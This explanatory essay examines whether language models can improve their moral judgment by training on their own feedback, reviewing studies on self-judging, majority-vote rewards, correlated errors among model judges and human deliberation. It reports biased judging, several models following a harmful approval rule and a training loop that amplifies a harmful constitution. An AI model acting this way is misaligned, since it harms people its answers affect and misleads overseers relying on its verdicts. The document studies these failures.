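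Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had people and models fill in a questionnaire about their values and then choose between courses of action in situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they stated and those their choices expressed was 0.41 for 47 people and 0.32 for ten models. The similarity is suggestive, but low correlations don't establish that either group acted against its judgment. Someone who generally ranks security above adventure can still have good reasons to tell a particular stranger to quit their job.

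People act against their better judgment because they are angry, tempted or afraid. The manager wrote her message while annoyed and reread it once she was calm. Dana's model had no job at risk, and the same weights produced different responses to the two prompts. But self-feedback training doesn't depend on why the verdict and the action differ. If the verdict is better, training on it can improve the action.

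### Young's linear model

Young turns this explanation into mathematics. The model represents each answer y to a prompt x as a list of numbers h(x, y) inside the network. One can treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and three directions in that space matter:

- **The generation direction, w.** The further an answer lies in this direction, the more likely the model is to write it: log P(y | x) = ⟨h(x, y), w⟩ + g(x). The term g(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
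- **The constitution's direction, v_c.** When the model judges by constitution c, it prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(⟨h₁ − h₂, v_c⟩), where the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **The true value direction, v\*.** The real quality of an answer is S = ⟨h, v\*⟩ + ε, where ε is random noise standing for everything relevant that h leaves out.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It is positive when two directions broadly agree, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other.

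Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Under these assumptions, the best solution replaces w with w + λv_c, where λ is larger if the penalty is weaker. In other words, training adds the judge's direction to the author's. For small λ, the average quality of the answers changes by approximately

λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩

so training improves the model if ⟨Σ_w v_c, v\*⟩ is positive and makes it worse if it is negative.

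Σ_w is a covariance matrix, which records how the features of the model's current answers vary together. It matters because a judge can only choose among answers the model writes. Suppose the model's gentle messages tend not to mention the error. Then preferring gentle messages trains the model to stop mentioning errors, and the result can be worse overall even though gentleness is good. If the features vary equally and independently, the condition reduces to ⟨v_c, v\*⟩ > 0.

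The theorem's condition is weaker than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that v_c must agree with v\* better than w does. If w already leans slightly towards v\*, even a judge with exactly the author's preferences can raise average quality, because it strengthens that tendency. A judge that agrees with v\* better than the author does can also bring the model's preferences closer to v\*.

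Young expects v_c to align better with v\* than w does, because most pretraining text has nothing to do with values. If only a small fraction η of that text concerns values, ⟨w, v\*⟩ should be about η. A constitution is directly about values, so ⟨v_c, v\*⟩ could be close to 1, which leaves a gap of about 1 − η. This is plausible, but Young assumes that the constitution aligns well with v\*, which is most of what needed explaining.

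### The example in two dimensions

Young illustrates the model with answers that vary in only two ways. The true value direction is v\* = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate matters morally. The untrained model has w = (0.1, 0.995) and is almost indifferent to it. With λ = 1, two different constitutions have these effects:

| Constitution | v_c | w + v_c | Rescaled to length 1 | Agreement with v\* |
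|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | (0.1, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| Well aimed | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | (0.63, 0.78) | 0.63 |
| Harmful | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | (−0.40, 0.92) | −0.40 |

The well-aimed constitution gives the model a strong preference for good answers. The harmful one makes it prefer bad answers, though it hardly distinguished between good and bad ones before training. The procedure is the same in both cases, and the model follows its own judgments just as closely.

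Even the well-aimed constitution has the side effect of increasing the second coordinate, which has no moral value, from 0.995 to 1.305. If that coordinate stood for length, the model would now write longer answers as well as better ones, because its judge scored longer answers slightly higher.

Young argues that harmful constitutions must exist if the pretraining text contained antisocial material that a prompt can draw on, and that they needn't look malicious. For example, an instruction to be authentic or to avoid preaching might be harmful. Some evidence for this comes from prompting a model without training it. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a 7-billion-parameter model to revise its text. With moral instructions, toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. With immoral instructions,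 the model's internal representations became more toxic than with no instruction. A single immoral instruction had this effect even after several rounds of moral ones.

### The ceiling

Even the best constitution can't draw out what the model doesn't encode. Young measures how well it encodes value by ρ, where

ρ² = ‖v\*‖² / (‖v\*‖² + σ_ε²)

Here ‖v\*‖² is the variation in quality that the model's representation captures, and σ_ε² is the variation it misses. ρ is 1 when the representation captures all of the variation and 0 when it captures none.

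Suppose the judge picks the better of two answers whose quality varies with standard deviation σ_S. A perfect judge gains σ_S/√π over picking at random. The best judge this model could provide gains ρσ_S/√π, so the shortfall is (1 − ρ)σ_S/√π. When ρ = 0.5, the model's judge gets half the possible gain. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports nearly the same proportion in a simulation where the judge chose the best of 4,096 answers. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth got 50.2 percent of a perfect judge's gain.

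More verdicts from the same model don't raise this ceiling, but using a model that encodes values better would. Young cites an experiment in which alignment quality fell by 4 percent when a small version of Google's PaLM 2 replaced a large one as judge, and by another 11 percent with a still smaller version. This result fits the prediction, but a larger model could also judge better because it follows instructions better.

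### What the model has to assume

The most important assumption is that a true value direction exists. Young acknowledges that communities disagree about what is harmful, and that "improvement" in the theorem means movement towards the values that internet text encodes. The theorem doesn't show whether those values are right. If most of the text a model learned from shared a moral mistake, a constitution could pick out that mistake very precisely, and training would succeed by every measure available inside the loop.

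The noise term is also too optimistic. Young treats everything the representation misses as random, so it averages out over many answers. But a prejudice found throughout the training text doesn't average out. In Young's model it would appear as a v_c that points away from v\*, and the loop never measures the angle between them.

The assumption that value is linear matters less. Young shows that for many curved relationships one can replace v\* with an average direction and keep the same condition. This fails for qualities that are best in moderation, such as frankness. Too much frankness made the manager's message cruel, but too little would leave the report's author unaware of the error. A constitution that favours frankness would therefore improve a timid model and make a blunt one worse.

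When there are several values, each needs its own direction, and a constitution improves them all at once only if it agrees with every direction. If the values conflict badly enough, no such constitution exists. The developer must then decide which value matters more, which Young describes as a moral choice as well as a technical one.

Young reports no experiments, but *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the assumption that a constitution picks out a direction, v_c. In six models, prompts asking for moral self-correction shifted the internal representations along directions that researchers could identify separately. Adding the same shift by hand could change the models' behaviour more than the prompt did. These results do not show whether v_c is close to v\*.

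### When the judge shares the author's mistake

Nobody can measure v\*, but researchers can check answers in arithmetic. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic to study what happens when a model is confidently wrong.

A model can reward itself by majority vote. It answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Suppose that out of 16 answers, ten give the same wrong number, four give the right number, and two give something else. The ten matching answers earn a reward and the four right ones earn nothing, so 14 of the 16 rewards are mistaken. Training then makes the wrong number more likely.

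Tan and colleagues describe such errors with three measures:

- **Reward noise** is the average difference between the reward an answer received and the reward it deserved. In the example it is 14/16, or 0.875.
- **Self-feedback bias** measures how closely the rewards follow the ones the model would have given on its own. It equals 1 minus the average difference between the two, so here it is 1.
- **Symmetry bias** compares how much the rewards undervalue right answers with how much they overvalue wrong ones. It is zero if mistakes hit right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if the rewards are too generous to wrong answers.

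To separate the effects of the three kinds of error, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic with rewards based on the correct answers, then deliberately introduced each kind. More noise lowered the model's final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model towards wrong answers instead of only weakening the push towards right ones. Tying rewards closely to the model's own opinion helped when that opinion was correct and hurt when it wasn't.

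The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several kinds of reward and tested it on six sets of competition-style problems:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote among its answers | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Checking against correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

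Training the model on its own verdicts roughly halved its accuracy, though a result from one small model doesn't show that self-judging always fails. Training it on its majority answers raised average accuracy but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts. The model probably learned to give its most common answer more consistently, which helps when that answer is right but otherwise removes the occasional lucky success.

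Even training on checked answers barely increased the share of problems the model solved at least once. Here too, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The paper's own method, which combines the judgments of several models, averaged 37.5 percent, close to the result with checked answers.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge might also approve its mistakes because they are its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so a model couldn't appear biased merely by writing better answers.

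All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring guide made little difference. When the judges were told who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the questions used for that comparison. Something in the answers themselves, such as their style or the kind of evidence they used, must have caused most of the bias.

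Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so a model that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right. The judges also preferred longer answers, ranking an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it. In Young's example, the second coordinate stands for this sort of irrelevant taste.

Other researchers think that much of what looks like favouritism is incompetence. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore had the judge choose between a better answer and its own wrong one, and also between that better answer and a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours itself, it should choose the wrong answer more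 often when that answer is its own.

On one test of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B put an average probability of 39.1 percent on its own inferior answer, only 6.8 points more than it put on other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 22.9 points. On a reading test, two of the three models listed were less likely to choose their own wrong answer than another model's. Across nine datasets and 16 models, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference stayed statistically significant.

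*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports an experiment in which apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. Before the controls, some of the ten judges scored their own answers higher and others scored them lower. These findings don't contradict the ranking study, which compared each judge with other judges and didn't establish which was right. But they suggest that a weak judge doesn't become reliable just by judging another author's answers.

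In a training loop, a wrong answer enters the training data whether the judge approves it because it can't work out the right one or because it favours its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, so the problem can extend beyond a model's own answers.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

Before training a model on its own feedback, one can ask it to review its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2023 result by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. A 2024 review added that many reported successes came from unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups. For example, some methods used the correct answers to guide the revision, so the model had outside help.

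Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and got more favourable results. One of their tasks was to make a long list of logical conditions true at the same time. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When the models reviewed their own answers, they removed about 66 percent of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6 to 93.6 percent correct and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

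On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75 percent of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Across different kinds of reasoning question, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). This figure is less reliable than it looks, because two language models rated how checkable each kind was. Still, models can often correct their reasoning unaided when the question itself provides a way to check the answer, so the old claim that they can't is now too strong.

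Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank sources of feedback from strongest to weakest, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unsupported opinion of itself at the bottom, and find that stronger feedback goes with stronger evidence of improvement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without outside sources, but steadier gains when outside sources were used.

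Moral self-correction has had some success because models can often recognise the problem in the text, such as an insult or a crude stereotype. But Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, argue that the ability is superficial. The models they studied could detect something immoral in their output but had trouble identifying its cause, and their corrections relied on shortcuts in how the training examples were phrased. A model can learn that a certain kind of sentence makes a reply acceptable without learning what was wrong with the first draft. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that rewrites became less harmful even when their critic's criticisms were inaccurate.

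### Mathematics has a check that ethics often lacks

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a program can run code to check whether it works. Neither result depends on what the model believes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that only formal domains, such as proofs, programs and games, have checkers that stay reliable when a model trains hard against them. A model's unaided verdict on a mathematical answer lacks this guarantee, as Tan and colleagues' results show, but someone can still find out afterwards that it was wrong.

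A model can also check parts of a moral question. It can verify that the manager's revised message still mentions the error and contains no insult, and it can check whether it judges two similar cases alike. These checks catch slips and inconsistencies, and a loop that removed such errors would be useful. But the checks don't settle whether frankness should have mattered more than kindness, or whether the two cases were alike in the morally relevant ways.

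A constitution helps by turning an open moral question into a narrower one about whether an answer follows a principle. A model may answer the narrower question well even when the principle is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested models on scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning before acting still made OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule. In Dana's case, reasoning led to honesty because honesty was the rule. A training loop that rewards the more carefully reasoned answer could therefore make a model follow a bad rule more closely.

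A developer also cannot count on the generation-judgment gap to improve the principles. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a specification is a judgment task, while writing one is a generation task. A model that reliably recognises acceptable answers may still leave some out when asked to list them. If a model writes the principles it will later judge by, anything it left out is also missing from the standard that might have revealed the omission.

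### Similar errors from different causes

People and models can both approve their own mistakes, but for different reasons. A person who defends a cruel message does so partly to keep thinking of themselves as kind, or to avoid apologizing. A model can approve its mistakes without having a self-image, because the same weights, shaped by the same data, produce both the answer and the judgment of it.

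If models judged their own answers unfairly to protect their self-image, hiding who wrote an answer should make the judge fairer than revealing it. Ansari and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. So remedies that help people by making a mistake less embarrassing have no obvious use when a model trains on its own feedback.

People have a similar problem. Someone who has never learned that a word is offensive won't notice it on rereading, however humble they are. The human finding about missing knowledge therefore still applies to models. A person reviewing their own view is unlikely to find an error that depends on a belief they still hold. A model judging answers in a training loop should likewise be unlikely to catch an error that its verdict shares with the answer, even when another model with the same belief wrote the answer.

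Human stubbornness is a much weaker guide to how models behave. Stanley and colleagues' participants usually kept their first decision whatever reasons they read, but models asked to reconsider can change their answers too readily. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score went down. None of the other models did this, and Haiku didn't do it on the other tasks, so it isn't a general trait. But a developer who expected a model to keep its first answer, as people usually do, would not have been checking for this error.

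## Reflection without other people's objections

If the manager believes that bluntness is a form of respect, she can reread her message ten times and find nothing wrong with it. A colleague who has received messages like it could quickly correct her. People correct many of their moral mistakes because somebody objects, but a model training on its own feedback has nobody to object. How much this matters depends on what objections do for people and whether anything in the training loop could do the same.

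### The interactionist account

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed that people evolved the ability to reason in order to argue with each other, both to persuade others and to judge their arguments. Haidt's comparison of the reasoner to a lawyer covers only the persuading. On Mercier and Sperber's interactionist account, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments. They look for reasons on their own side and settle for the first one that seems good enough. This saves effort, because a listener who isn't convinced will usually explain why, and the speaker can then work on a better argument. People are much stricter with other people's arguments, since accepting a bad one could harm them.

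A discussion between people who disagree therefore corrects much of the bias, while someone thinking alone collects more reasons for what they already believed. Mercier concludes that reasoning gives better results the more the participants disagree, because they then spend more effort evaluating arguments than producing them.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer, then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of these was their own. Among participants who didn't notice, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it defended a wrong answer, so the stricter standard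 also helped them tell good arguments from bad.

About half of the participants noticed the trick, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems. Some of those who remained may not have been paying attention when they wrote their arguments or when they read them.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle that involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 percent of students working alone got it right, compared with 75 percent of groups. Mercier and Sperber said in a 2018 interview with ProSocial World that members of such groups still argue lazily for their own answers, but whoever has the best answer is much more likely to convince the others.

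A critic might reply that people who argue to win should refuse to change their minds when someone contradicts them. Evans (2011) raises a different objection in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. He allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks it later took on a wider role in human thought. This would explain why people sometimes reason well alone, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so reliably.

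The logic puzzle also has a correct answer that one student can demonstrate to the rest. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that morality is a harder test for their account. People may be able to reason their way past a moral intuition on their own, or even sound arguments from others may fail to change their minds.

### What discussion does to moral judgments

Discussion seems to change how people reason about moral questions. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of moral education programmes. Programmes in which people discussed moral dilemmas with each other raised scores on a test of moral reasoning by about 0.4 standard deviations, while ordinary academic courses raised them by about 0.1. The test gives higher scores to people who appeal to general principles, so calling the change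 an improvement assumes that appealing to principles is the better way to reason.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues reported larger changes in opinion. They brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss national policy in mixed groups. The share of Republican participants who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 percent to 40 percent. But the voters also read balanced briefing papers and questioned experts, so the figures can't show how much of the change came from arguing with each other.

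Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) tried to separate the effects of reflection and discussion in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, a study of a small Australian citizens' jury considering the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. This is evidence against the idea that only discussion changes people's minds. It is weak evidence that solitary reflection does, though, because the jurors were listening to witnesses and knew they would soon have to debate the question.

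Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. This is the opposite of what Fishkin and colleagues found. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group was either all liberal or all conservative. After talking, liberals were generally more liberal and conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and the members of each group differed less from each other.

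The interactionist account predicts that a group will polarise if nobody in it disagrees, because everyone contributes arguments for the same side and nobody examines them severely. Landemore and Mercier's *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* discusses polarisation and Goodin's case for private reflection as two challenges to the value of public debate. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that like-minded people needn't polarise when they discuss something they haven't settled. The small, largely Quaker group that campaigned against the British slave trade agreed that the trade was wrong, but could still argue usefully about practical matters. A group therefore needs disagreement on the point at issue to protect it from its own bias, and having more people doesn't guarantee that disagreement.

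Groups can also shift toward a view their members didn't initially favor. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had people judge moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing than their members had been individually to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. The shift mostly disappeared when people judged alone again. In a second experiment, people were less anxious during and after the discussion, and the researchers suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of endorsing a harmful act.

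This is a gain if the anxiety was a distraction that kept people from counting lives properly. But it may have been an appropriate reaction to the thought of killing someone, which became easier to ignore once four other people shared the decision. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and that uncertainty is a reason not to treat a group's verdict as the standard for an individual's.

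### Asking the same judge again

A developer has several possible substitutes for the objections a person would hear from others. The cheapest is to ask the same model again, with or without a prompt to look for faults, or to run a copy of it as a second judge. A different model or human reviewers could also do the judging. How much each of these adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the original judge.

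In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guess alone. With an immediate second guess, the improvement was about a tenth of what they would have got by averaging with another person's guess. After three weeks, it was about a third.

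The mathematics of averaging explains why a second guess from the same person adds so little. Suppose n judges score an answer. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because each of the n judges contributes σ² and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

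σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With ten judges and ρ = 0.8, the variance of their average is 0.82σ², only slightly below the σ² of a single judge. With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.28σ². As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ² but never falls below it, so two judges with ρ = 0.2 have a lower variance (0.60σ²) than a thousand with ρ = 0.8 (0.80σ²).

The same is largely true of people's guesses. Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem analysed 1.2 million guesses from three prize competitions in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). Averaging many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than averaging two guesses from different people.

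The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge scores long answers a point too high, the average is also a point too high, however many judges there are.

The delay between guesses in Vul and Pashler's study probably helped because people had forgotten some of what led them to their first guess. A developer can get this effect without a delay by leaving the model's first verdict out of the prompt. But the same weights produce both verdicts, so averaging them mostly removes the randomness in the model's choice of words. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer, which made the scores steadier but gave the model no new reasons for them.

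Asking for objections to an answer should help more than asking the same question again. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, told people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for these people than for people who had merely guessed twice.

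A prompt can give a model the same instructions, but repeating them seems to help little. In a study described by Chen and colleagues, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55 percent over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded what they had written. When the researchers added one outside check in the third round, the work began to progress again.

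A copy of the model has the same weights, so its judgments differ from the original's only through random choices. Retraining the copy separately helps only partly, because its errors still tend to overlap with the original's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the training examples. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

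### Different models, similar mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so even another company's model may be a limited substitute for another person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

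Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Their majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

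The averaging formula gives a convenient way to express such results. A panel of n judges reduces the variance as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues both use this number, and *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the limit it approaches as the panel grows, 1/ρ.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
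| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Thirteen judges, three datasets (*RoPoLL*) | 0.49 to 0.71 | at most 2.0 to 1.4 |

The small open models were more independent than the leading ones, but also much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the last column measures variance and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On a general test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92 percent accurate on average and reached 93.3 percent by voting. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, which is closer to moral judgment, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was 68 percent accurate, below their individual average of 71 percent.

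On the same safety comparisons, a panel of six leading models and five small ones scored 71.3 percent. The weaker judges helped because they made different mistakes. On the general test, though, the mixed panel scored 91.5 percent, slightly less than the three leading models alone.

An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on about 3 percent of the questions in each set, far more often than those averages implied.

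Human errors overlap less than models' errors. On the three datasets, by Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges and the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast real events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

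Not every pair of models is so similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses to 62 tasks differed from the desired responses. For Claude and Gemini, these deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. The forecasting study included versions of the same two model families and found a correlation of 0.74, so a developer would have to measure the overlap on the task in question.

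Some of this overlap may reflect bad reference answers, or questions that anyone would find hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Bad reference answers are a bigger worry for moral questions, because if the annotators share a prejudice, a model that rejects it will seem wrong.

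Voting can also discard the right answer when models disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, so a model with the right answer was often outvoted. In Moshman and Geil's groups, a student with the right answer could explain it to the others.

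### Moral deliberation among several models

Researchers have therefore had models exchange arguments about moral questions. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models gave their verdicts at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 percent of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent.

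If the models had been following the best argument, we would expect smaller differences between them. When the models answered in turn, the order also influenced the result, because GPT and Gemini tended to conform to earlier answers. A developer who trained on the agreed verdict might therefore be training on the verdict of whichever model was least likely to change its answer, or whichever answered first.

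In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between individuals and groups with six language models. On dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, every model rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion in a pair or a group of three. The result matches the human one, but the cause seems different. People in groups became more sensitive to outcomes, while groups of models gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial between the people involved.

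Lower anxiety can't have caused the models' shift in the way Keshmirian and colleagues proposed for people. Someone relying on the human experiment would therefore have predicted the right result for the wrong reason, and we can't assume that whatever reduces the effect in people will reduce it in models. The risk for training is that a panel of models changes the moral standard while appearing only to apply it more carefully. Chen and colleagues describe evidence that long conversations between models drift towards a few fixed states whatever the topic, and a panel in such a state would raise few new objections.

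### Improving alone or among peers

Another line of research lets a model see what other models have tried, without asking them to agree. *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models improving alone with models learning from each other, using five models from different companies. In the social condition, each model could read the records of all five models' earlier attempts. In the solitary condition, each model saw only its own records but got as many attempts as the whole group combined, so the group did not get more practice.

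In a trading game, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with access to the other models' records, while Kimi K2.5, which had done best alone, did worse. On a machine learning research task, no model showed a confirmed benefit, although the researchers had the resources for only one task. Pan and colleagues suggest that peers help a model that would otherwise explore too narrowly, and distract one that already has a good strategy.

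Sharing more records didn't always raise scores. In a separate run of the trading game, the models averaged 28 with no shared records and 39 with all of them, but 55 when they saw only the previous winner's record. DeepSeek, which had done better with other models than alone in the main comparison, scored lower with all the records than with none. The effects on individual models may therefore be less stable than the main result suggests.

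In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let models write instructions for themselves, revise them, and copy their peers' instructions. Models that could copy did no better than solitary ones using the same amount of computing. In groups of five GPT-OSS-120B models, the final instructions descended from a single early discovery on average, compared with nearly five when the models worked alone. Copying usually helps the model that copies, but it makes the group's members more alike. This raises ρ in the averaging formula and makes each member less useful as a check on the others.

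*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result for coding agents, which improved substantially more when they evolved as a group and shared their experience. Its method builds in this sharing, whereas Jha and colleagues let each model decide when to copy. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) compares teams that collaborate, compete or conform. In one already strong team, collaboration and competition added 1.7 to 6.0 points, and conformity always came last.

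None of these experiments involved moral questions, and the models had scores showing which of their peers' ideas worked. In a moral discussion, a model could copy its peers just as easily, but it would have no score showing whether the view it copied was good or just common.

### Training text as a substitute for society

The strongest objection to all this is that a language model does not reflect alone. While a hermit can draw on only one life's experience, a model has learned from the writing of millions of people who disagreed with each other, including philosophers, novelists and people describing conflicts at work. The constitution adds the conclusions of people who have argued about what it should contain. When the model judges an answer, it may be drawing on more objections than any committee could raise.

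In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) develops this idea from Rawls's veil of ignorance. The veil requires people to forget who they are, which they can't really do. A model has no class, race or family of its own, but can represent the arguments of people who do. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" and offers it as a hypothesis to test. A model might instead average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the language of rights and inclusion that its later training rewarded.

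The objection is right about the information available to a model. The manager's model was probably trained on thousands of accounts of humiliating messages from a boss. If prompted to reply as the report's author, it can very likely produce the complaint the author would make. A person thinking alone often can't do this, so the human evidence about solitary reflection may well be too pessimistic here.

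But a stored objection only helps if it affects the judge's verdict. Bai and colleagues gave the judge a principle, and Yuan and colleagues gave it a scoring guide, but nothing required it to consider what each affected person would say. Someone has to suspect a particular kind of fault before they can write a prompt that asks about it, whereas a person hurt by a message can report it without such a prompt.

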